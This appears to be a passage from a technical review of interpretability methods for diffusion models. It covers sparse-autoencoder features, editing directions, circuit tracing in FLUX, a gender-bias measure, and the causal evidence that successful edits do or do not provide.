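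These reconstructions omit between a quarter and two-fifths of the variance. Replacing the output of down.2.1 with its reconstruction visibly changed the images, with an average perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.26. Surkov and colleagues avoid this error when editing by adding a feature's direction directly to the original activation. Because the edit works even with an incomplete dictionary, its success does not show that the dictionary describes the whole layer.

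In their main test, they generated two images from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They moved the features inside one animal's outline into the other image's generation. For a given amount of change to the image, editing with sparse features matched the new prompt better than editing with single neurons or whole activations in eight of nine types of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The dictionaries also worked without retraining in the ordinary multi-step version of Stable Diffusion XL.

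Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (*Revelio*, 2025) measured how specific features are at different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They passed photographs through the denoiser with little noise and an empty prompt, averaged each layer's activations over the spatial grid, and trained dictionaries with 32 active features. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels, with a lower value meaning a more specific feature.

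At the bottleneck, the average was 9.5 for a dataset of 37 pet breeds, 9.4 for the 101 object categories of Caltech-101 and 25.4 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If the classes were equally common and numbered in sequence, random images would give about 10.7, 29 and 289. The bottleneck features therefore barely separate breeds but separate broader categories. A later layer in the upsampling path separated breeds best. The measure is flawed because it depends on how the classes are numbered. A feature shared by breeds 1 and 2 looks far more specific than one shared by breeds 1 and 37, and many similar ImageNet classes have neighbouring numbers.

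### Layout first, then style

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate dictionaries for the first, middle and last of 50 sampling steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did this for the bottleneck and the blocks on either side of it, again using 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers. At the bottleneck, 20 active features explained 63% of the variance at the first step and 57% at the middle and last steps.

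They used the features to predict where each object named in the prompt would appear in the finished image. At the first step, when the predicted clean image is still a featureless blur, predictions from the bottleneck features had an average overlap of 0.26 with the object's true position. Overlap here is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The predictions are rough, since two equal squares offset by half their width would score 0.33. Accuracy stopped improving by about the middle of sampling.

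They also tried to change the image in two tests. In one, they strengthened the features for an object, such as a dog, in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere. In the other, they added a feature for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting at every point of the grid. They counted a style edit as successful if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount.

| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Change to the image in style edits (LPIPS) |
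| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance is 25% for the object's position. For style, an edit with no consistent effect would succeed about half the time, so the success rates overstate how well the edits work. The average gain in CLIP similarity was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other stages, which is stronger evidence that style edits work best there.

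The position test also used edit strengths of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, so some of the drop from 80% to 35% could come from the weaker edit. Tinaz and colleagues suggest they needed such a large value early because the skip connections and the separate run without a prompt, used for guidance in text-to-image models, both bypass the edit. Still, the order agrees with the evidence from critical windows that broad features settle first.

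### What a feature depends on

A dictionary's features can also depend on its random starting weights, because training can end in many different solutions. Surkov and colleagues mention preliminary evidence from earlier work that different runs find largely the same features. Tinaz and colleagues matched features across timesteps by the similarity of their labels, and the cartoon feature was number 1,722 of 5,120 in all three dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries started from the same weights, so the starting weights seem to influence a feature's position in the dictionary. Training several dictionaries on the same activations from different starting weights could show whether the starting weights also influence which features are learned.

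Some features may reflect how the autoencoder was trained more than they reflect the denoiser. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only at certain corners or edges, whatever the image showed. They suggest that if the autoencoder can't find k meaningful features, it uses the remaining ones to reduce the reconstruction error.

### Naming the features

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Surkov and colleagues gave such images to GPT-4o, which produced labels like "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" for features of the down.2.1 block. To test the labels, they generated images from the 100 prompts most similar to each one. On average, the labeled feature was active in 60% of these images, compared with 6% of random ones. For the other three blocks, the labels were too poor to use.

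Strongly activating images are also a biased sample, because they omit the weaker activations that make up most of a feature's activity. Whatever these images share is only associated with the feature. Tinaz and colleagues avoid language models by comparing each feature's map with the outlines of objects in 40,000 generated images. They label the feature with an object's name if the overlap exceeds 0.5. This ties the label to a place in the image but favours objects over properties such as mood or lighting.

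*CASL* argues that naming features from their top-activating images is especially unreliable for vision, because a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes, so it is unclear which feature should get the name. It therefore starts with a concept and then finds the features for it. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck activations of a frozen U-Net. For each concept, it then fits a linear map from the coefficients s to a shift Δh, using 1,000 images and a loss like Asyrp's. It assigns the features with the largest weights in this map to the concept, and the edit changes only their contributions.

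To score the result, the same work introduces the Editing Precision Ratio:

EPR = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

Classifiers measure both changes, ignoring their signs. For smiling, the ratio was 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five editing methods and 3.20 for Asyrp. The gains were smaller for "young" (1.82 against 1.69), beards (2.16 against 2.06) and big noses (1.06 against 1.04). The scores varied widely between images.

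The ratio can be high despite a serious side effect. If an edit changes its target by 2 and age by 2, but leaves nine other attributes alone, the average side effect is 0.2 and the ratio is 10. The ratio also ignores signs, so an edit that removes a smile scores as well as one that adds it. Finally, the shift uses the directions of the new linear map, not those of the autoencoder's decoder. A good edit therefore shows that the coefficients help predict a useful shift, but not that the decoder's directions represent "smiling".

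Another way to interpret a feature is to create an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, did this for a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. They started from an image generated with the feature strengthened, then adjusted its latent code over 100 rounds to increase the feature's activation. In each round they added fresh noise suited to the chosen timestep, or left it out if that gave a clearer picture. They also penalized fine-grained noise and values the decoder rarely encounters.

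Images optimised to activate one sparse feature showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The images that normally activated it shared this diagonal composition but no object or texture, so the pattern would have been hard to spot from them alone. Optimising for another feature produced human figures at two of three timesteps. Optimising for single channels of the same layer, instead of dictionary features, gave jumbled animal parts or noise. The evaluation was by eye. The optimised images for the diagonal feature reached activations of 7 to 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4, so they may exaggerate the feature or include patterns that never occur in ordinary use.

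### Concepts in the cross-attention weights

In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) look for concepts in the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1's cross-attention layers, without training a dictionary. Each attention head multiplies the text embedding by a fixed matrix to get the features it adds to the image. The researchers compute this matrix's singular vectors and compare how much each one contributes for two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". The vectors whose contributions differ most represent the concept, here Van Gogh's style.

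Removing the top 15% to 20% of these components eliminated the concept, while removing more than 30% could damage the whole image. Related styles, such as Van Gogh's and Monet's, shared some components. The most important components often did not have the largest singular values. Because the matrices are the same at every sampling step, they need to be decomposed only once.

### What replaces h-space in a transformer

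In a diffusion transformer, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The transformer has no bottleneck, so researchers can study either the stream itself or the update that one block adds to it. *D-Scope* (2026) studies the stream, focusing on the vectors that represent image patches.

Surkov and colleagues chose the update made by layer 18 of FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast text-to-image transformer, because the layer's activations were larger than those of other layers and because removing or replacing them strongly affected the image. Their dictionary has 12,288 features for vectors of 3,072 numbers, with 20 active at a time. To edit an image, they add a feature's direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. The features transferred to a slower version of FLUX that uses 25 steps.

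Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, avoid choosing a layer by training a dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt, another transformer. The dictionaries cover all timesteps, so the autoencoder first rescales and shifts each activation by amounts that depend on the timestep. With 73,728 features, the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations was 0.964 on new data. Training on a random sixteenth of the image patches raised the similarity from 0.935 to 0.962. The timestep adjustment added only the last 0.002, but it reduced the squared error by about a fifth.

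This accuracy comes with lower sparsity. If the reported 5% is the share of features active at once, each vector of 4,608 numbers needs about 3,700 coefficients, compared with 10 to 32 in most of the U-Net studies, so the description is hardly simpler than the vector itself. Huang and colleagues found features for depth, object classes and parts such as an eagle's beak by searching with images that contained them. This confirms that such features exist, but not how many of the 73,728 have a clear meaning.

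The mean differences and principal components from earlier sections also work in transformers when computed from a block's cross-attention outputs for pairs of prompts that differ in one concept. Averaging these outputs over all patches works better for changing style or expression than for changing one part of the image. Adding a direction tends to be more reliable than subtracting it, probably because the prompt still supplies the concept being subtracted.

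### Tracing how features influence each other

A dictionary for one layer does not explain how its features arise from those in earlier layers. The main obstacle is the MLP in each block, a small nonlinear network that processes each position separately. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) replaces these networks in FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Its features therefore link the MLP's input to its output. In tests at three layers, transcoders matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features.

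The first 19 blocks of FLUX keep text and image in separate streams that meet only in attention. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks. To trace one target feature for a given prompt and step, they simplify the model in three ways:

- Each transcoder stands in for its MLP, plus a stored correction for its error.
- The attention weights stay at the values they had for this prompt.
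- The scaling factors that normalise the activations also stay fixed.

The simplified model gives the same output as the original for this prompt, but the target's value before its ReLU is now a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is

z · (f · g)

where z is the earlier feature's activation, f is its direction in the MLP's output, and g is the gradient of the target's value with respect to that output. Suppose g is (0.5, −0.2) for a feature that represents red. A "stop sign" feature with activation 2 and direction (1, 0) contributes 1.0. A "white" feature with activation 3 and direction (0, 1) contributes −0.6. The total is 0.4, so the red feature is active even though the prompt asked for white.

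Mazur and colleagues repeat the calculation for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 times. This takes about 40 minutes on one graphics card. They then merge copies of the same feature at different positions and remove weak connections. For targets in the image stream, features account for 46% of the total in the final graph. Transcoder errors and unexplored branches account for 30%, the initial image and text embeddings for 12%, and discarded connections for the rest. For targets in the text stream, features account for 84%.

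The graphs changed greatly over the four sampling steps. Across 20 image features, the share of influence from the text stream fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

### Cats, dogs and white stop signs

One graph contained a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and had negative connections to cat features. Mazur and colleagues tested it on 36 images of dogs, judged by annotators who did not know which edit each image had received. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 images but produced only one cat. Inverting the feature that opposes cats produced no cats. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 images, even though each edit was weaker than when used alone. This difference in strength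 makes the comparison less clean.

In a second circuit, text features that link stop signs with red outweigh those for the requested colour, so the model draws a "white stop sign" in red. Suppressing only the red image feature corrected a minority of images. Also suppressing three of the text features corrected between 26 and 30 of the 30 images for each of three prompts.

Since suppressing four features could work better than one whatever the choice, Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the other three. One annotator judged 240 images for each method, covering eight prompts:

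| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| From the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

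The graph's advantage over joint activity in producing the right colour is not statistically significant. Its main benefit is that it destroys fewer objects. Of the 33 objects it did destroy, 30 came from a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", and only three came from the other seven prompts. The model may link redness so closely to strawberries that suppressing redness also removes the strawberry.

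The graph's features had a larger advantage in two other transformers, where a vision-language model judged the results. Among images that initially had the wrong colour, the graph's features corrected 82% in FLUX.1 [dev] and 66% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while features chosen by joint activity corrected 63% and 41%.

In an exploratory search for these circuits, Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the examples do not show how often a graph is informative. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can trace information through attention but can't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Each graph also ends at one internal feature, so it does not cover how FLUX's 38 further blocks, which process text and image together, turn that feature into part of a picture.

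## What a successful edit shows about the model

Suppose a direction adds glasses to a face. Someone could take this as evidence for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Moving along the direction adds glasses.
2. It adds glasses and changes nothing else.
3. The denoiser uses the same variable when it generates people with glasses without any editing.
4. The variable predicts what the model will do in cases that nobody has tried yet.

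A few good example pictures support only the first claim. Each of the others needs a test of its own.

### Whether the attribute changes

A fair test is to apply the direction to new examples and compare the results with those of random directions of the same size. Jedryszek and colleagues' helix and coil directions for Boltz-1 passed this test on 97 new proteins. Haas and colleagues also found that their principal components beat random directions, but they judged this by eye.

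Judging by eye is risky when there are many candidate directions. Haas and colleagues' Jacobian method can produce 150 for a single face. If each of 150 meaningless directions had a 5% chance of resembling some attribute in a handful of pictures, seven or eight would, and a figure showing only those would look convincing. Researchers could guard against this by naming the directions on one set of images, having people who don't know the names judge them on another set, and reporting every candidate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported every candidate, and their assessors found only 28% of the face directions interpretable.

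CLIP can replace the human judge, but its scores reflect what it has learned from captioned pictures. If it associates chopsticks with Japanese food, adding chopsticks can raise the score for "Japanese" even if the food stays the same. This risk is greater when a method also uses CLIP to find its directions, as Asyrp does.

One safeguard is to compare CLIP with human labels for each attribute. *SCALEX* reports that CLIP classified apparent gender correctly in 96% of 1,800 generated images labelled by hand. This supports using CLIP to classify apparent gender in similar images, but not attributes such as age or cuisine.

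### Naming directions with prompts

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, avoid naming directions by eye by starting from the prompt. SCALEX is a later version of the same method. To measure gender bias for a profession, it works as follows:

1. Write a neutral prompt, such as "a doctor examining an X-ray in a radiology room", and add "male" or "female" to make two more.
2. Run Stable Diffusion on all three prompts and record the bottleneck activations.
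3. Compute the difference Δ = d(h_f, h_0) − d(h_m, h_0), where h_f, h_m and h_0 are the activations for the female, male and neutral prompts, and d is cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors).

If Δ is positive, the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. Comparing prompts from the same starting noise and averaging over several such noises reduces the effect of chance.

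Activations recorded during ordinary sampling were noisy and varied with the timestep. The researchers therefore added a latent consistency adapter, a small set of extra weights that lets the model predict the finished image in one step, and recorded only that step. The vectors come from this modified model, and the evidence that they also work in the original is a set of example edits.

The table compares Δ with the share of women, as classified by CLIP, in images generated from the neutral prompts.

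| Profession | Δ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Women in images | Δ, Stable Diffusion XL | Women in images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.011 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.009 | 42% | 0.017 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.014 | 12% | 0.019 | 3% |
| Lawyer | 0.015 | 25% | 0.040 | 10% |
| Farmer | 0.015 | 23% | 0.047 | 10% |
| Doctor | 0.017 | 45% | 0.037 | 23% |
| Police officer | 0.030 | 10% | 0.062 | 7% |
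| Engineer | 0.039 | 2% | 0.043 | 7% |
| Construction worker | 0.043 | 2% | 0.074 | 0% |
| Pilot | 0.047 | 2% | 0.092 | 0% |

Across the ten professions, the correlation between Δ and the share of women is about −0.86 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 in XL. Δ is therefore informative but rough. In version 1.5, for example, chefs and doctors have similar values of Δ, but women appear in 12% of the images of chefs and 45% of those of doctors.

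The results also depend on the wording. In version 1.5, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" gave values that correlated at 0.92 with the originals, while "Ms." and "Mr." gave 0.72. In XL, the correlation for "Ms." and "Mr." was 0.50. A few of the prompts listed as neutral indicate gender, including "A lawyer reviewing documents at his desk before a trial" and one about a teacher and "her students". With ten prompts per profession, one such prompt could noticeably shift the average. Both papers report the same figures for version 1.5, so SCALEX does not independently confirm them.

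A vector derived from a prompt may contain more than the prompt names. If "female doctor" also tends to produce younger doctors, Δ mixes gender with age. SCALEX treats such consistent differences as associations the model has learned. This is reasonable for finding bias, but it means the "gender" direction includes whatever else changes with the word.

It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from the denoiser. Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes the prompt first, so the same distances computed from the text embeddings might predict the images equally well. Neither paper reports this comparison.

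The method can also find associations that nobody set out to test. When the researchers grouped the activations for 24,700 food captions, the dishes in one group had nothing in common except square plates, and another group contained rectangular plates. Adding the average vector of the square-plate group to a new image put the food on a square plate.

### Whether anything else changes

Showing that a direction changes only its target attribute requires measuring other attributes too. Haas and colleagues did this for five facial attributes and found that some side effects remained even after projection. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) found in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food* that, for images of food, even deciding what counts as a side effect is difficult.

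Concept Algebra, which Zihao Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to change one kind of property, such as style, while keeping the rest. It runs the denoiser on prompts that differ only in style and finds the main directions in which the outputs differ. If P is the projection onto those directions, the edited output is

s_edit = (I − P) · s_original + P · s_new

For example, if the first of two numbers represents style, an original output of (3, 5) and a new one of (9, 1) combine to give (9, 5). This works only if the style's effect on the image does not depend on the content.

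Zeng and colleagues used cuisine as the style and ingredients or dishes as the content. They measured how clearly the cuisines separated in the style subspace using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups. They then removed each ingredient's average and spread and measured the score again. A large increase means the ingredients had been affecting the supposed cuisine directions.

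The score rose from 0.33 to 0.61 with prompts of the form "chicken in Chinese cuisine", but only from 0.61 to 0.63 with "food in Chinese cuisine made with chicken". So whether the two properties were separable depended on the wording of the prompt. An attempt to turn bread into Japanese cuisine raised the score from −0.17 to 0.54, which suggests severe mixing.

This mixing is visible in the images. The bread became sushi with a bread-like top, and the bread of a sandwich became a plate for sushi. Edits towards Asian cuisine often added chopsticks and small side dishes. Edits towards "boiled" or "poached" often changed the surroundings instead of the food.

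Zeng and colleagues suggest that the denoiser's output, where Concept Algebra operates, may emphasise texture over meaning. They also used only one prompt per cuisine to find the directions, so a single dish such as sushi may have stood for all Japanese food. They did not test either explanation.

These edits change the cuisine in some sense, and might count as successes by CLIP score. Chopsticks could be a side effect or part of "Japanese cuisine", depending on the definition, so the term has to be defined before testing whether an edit is specific. This is easier with faces because people mostly agree on what should stay the same when someone puts on glasses.

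### From association to intervention

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about interpreting language models, sorts claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The first level, association, is about whether two things occur together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing one changes the other. The third, the counterfactual level, is about whether a particular output would have been different if something had been changed. Evidence at one level does not establish claims at the next.

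A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study attributes this to the field's loose vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. For example, "encodes" can mean that a classifier can read a property from the activations, or that the model uses that property in its computation.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measures the gap between association and intervention in four language models. It first proves that observing natural activations generally cannot determine the effect of an edit. Suppose the second of two activations is always zero on natural inputs. Then "the output equals the first activation" and "the output equals the first plus five times the second" fit the observations equally well. But adding 1 to the second activation has no effect under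 the first rule and raises the output by 5 under the second.

In one example, a model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the sparse feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed that probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of removing a feature. Where removal had an effect, predictions from the model's gradient had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear fit to natural activations, partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The gradient was also a good predictor of the effect of adding a feature, up to the feature's maximum natural activation, but it usually failed at five times that strength.

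The proof does not depend on anything specific to language, so it also applies to denoisers. However, it covers only edits that move activations outside the subspace in which the observed activations vary. Principal components and mean differences lie within that subspace for the images used to compute them, so the proof doesn't cover them. Directions from a sparse autoencoder's decoder or a trained shift network may lie outside it.

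Most diffusion studies apply the edits they propose, so they don't rely on association alone. The warning applies more to naming a sparse feature from the images that activate it, or to interpreting SCALEX's distances as causal. Nobody seems to have measured the gap in a diffusion model. Measuring it would be harder than in a language model, because an edit at an early step changes the input to every later step.

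### Whether the model uses the variable

Showing that a model uses a variable requires evidence from ordinary generation as well as a successful edit. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for both in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations which parts of the finished image would belong to the main object. The labels came from another network, which located the object in the finished images.

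Overlap with the correct region averaged 0.84 out of 1 by the fifth of 15 steps, when the image still looked very noisy. At the last step it was 0.85, while the best result from a network with random weights was 0.30. The information therefore comes from training and is available early enough to affect the layout.

They then kept the prompt and starting noise the same and changed the activations in the first five steps until the probe predicted that the object had moved by about 100 pixels in each direction. In 1,851 edited images, the median overlap between the intended and actual regions was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for a null baseline. A similar edit to depth also worked. This is some of the strongest evidence that a diffusion model uses an internal variable, but the optimised changes could still work in some other way.

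Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads and used probes to choose 16 that seemed to represent truthfulness. A simple edit at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they optimised the edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. For 5 of the 24 heads they tried individually, editing that head alone was enough.

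An optimised edit can therefore succeed in places that have no special connection to the concept. Asyrp also optimises its shift, so its success is weak evidence that the bottleneck is where the model represents smiling. Kwon and colleagues compared layers and found that the bottleneck worked best, but neighbouring layers could also produce the edit. Haas and colleagues' mean differences are better evidence because they come from natural activations without optimisation.

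### Effects the model may never produce by itself

An edit can also work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a network of three hidden units. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but if an edit made it nonzero, the output would include twice its value. The third copies the input and passes it to the output, so it alone produces the network's normal output.

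When the network runs on an input of 1, we can try to make it behave as if the input were 3 by editing only the direction that combines the first two units equally. Changing the input from 1 to 3 normally changes the first unit by 2 and leaves the second at 0. The edit keeps only the part of this change that lies along the combined direction, which is a change of 1 in each unit. The second unit therefore becomes 1, which adds 2 to the output and brings it to 3. The edit produces the intended output, although neither unit affects the output in normal use.

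The same work suggests two checks. One is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and see whether the edit still works. The other is to measure how much natural examples vary along the remaining part. If they hardly vary, that part is probably inactive in normal use.

Another warning sign is an edit along one direction that has a larger effect than replacing all the activations at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a language-model example in which an edit along one direction reduced the preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer's activations changed it by 8%.

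Similarly, a learned shift in Stable Diffusion's bottleneck can change the image much more than swapping all the activations there does. The shift may be larger than the usual differences between images' activations, or it may act through a mechanism that plays no part in generating ordinary images. Measuring how much natural activations vary along the learned shift would help distinguish these explanations. There is less reason for suspicion in face models, because swapping their bottleneck activations does change the person.

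In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. Some of these changes are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others activate hidden pathways. Keeping edits small doesn't fully prevent this, because an edit no larger than the natural differences between activations can still activate such a pathway.

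Some researchers consider these worries less important. A direction that reliably adds glasses to new faces gives causal knowledge about the network, even if the network never uses that direction by itself. Wu and colleagues similarly answered the hidden-pathway argument by saying that such effects can still be meaningful. Neel Nanda and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks.

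Joshi and colleagues agree that a steering direction can be a useful "control handle", but they object that success on one task does not indicate when the method will stop working. They would want the direction to work on different kinds of data, affect a limited set of behaviours and combine predictably with other edits before calling it a variable that the model uses.

The two sides disagree mostly about what an edit explains, not whether it works. Someone retouching photographs only needs a way to control the image. But explaining why a model draws few female pilots requires knowing what happens in the model when nobody edits it, and finding a direction that can turn male pilots into women doesn't show that.

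### Predicting new cases

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a neuron that makes a translation system choose masculine words. If every doctor in the data is male, interpreting the neuron as "doctor" fits as well as interpreting it as "male". The two interpretations lead to different predictions for a female doctor, so testing that case would distinguish them.

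SCALEX comes close to a predictive test because it compares internal distances with the share of women in unedited images. But the researchers measured this relation on the same ten professions they report. A stronger test would fit the relation on those ten, predict the share of women for new professions, and only then generate the images. It should also compare these predictions with predictions from the text embeddings alone.

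Mazur and colleagues tested their circuits differently, and the approach that corrected white stop signs also worked for other prompts and models. The approach predicts the results of interventions, though the researchers had selected promising circuits first.

Lee and colleagues also rated four families of methods against their three standards, and none met all three. They judged sparse autoencoders not reproducible and only possibly falsifiable or predictive. Probes did better on reproducibility. The ratings are their own judgements and draw mostly on work with language models.

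### What studies usually measure

*Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 studies, found mainly by searching for work published from 2020 to March 2025. Latent spaces were the most common subject, with 35 studies. Of these, 20 concerned h-space, 10 the compressed codes of latent diffusion models and 5 the noisy images. But the h-space group is broad, and includes NoiseCLR, whose directions replace the text embedding, and DisDiff, which trains a new encoder.

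The review classifies studies by application rather than by dataset. Of the 81 studies, 73 concerned image generation and text-to-image models, and the other eight covered areas such as robotics, audio and neuroscience. Stable Diffusion with a U-Net appeared in 35 studies and diffusion transformers in four, so much of the evidence came from an architecture that newer systems are replacing.

A review by Lakhani and colleagues found that evaluation still relied heavily on two scores for generated images, the Fréchet Inception Distance and the Inception Score. Both can detect an edit that ruins the images, but neither tests whether a direction is correctly named or whether the model uses it. They can also miss changes in content. In one study in the review, using more sampling steps improved the Fréchet Inception Distance but made the mix of attributes in the images less like the training data.

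The review's quality checklist includes whether each study provides evidence for its interpretation, such as visualisations or metrics. It does not require a random baseline, blind judges or a prediction made in advance, so a study could meet this criterion with a set of example pictures.
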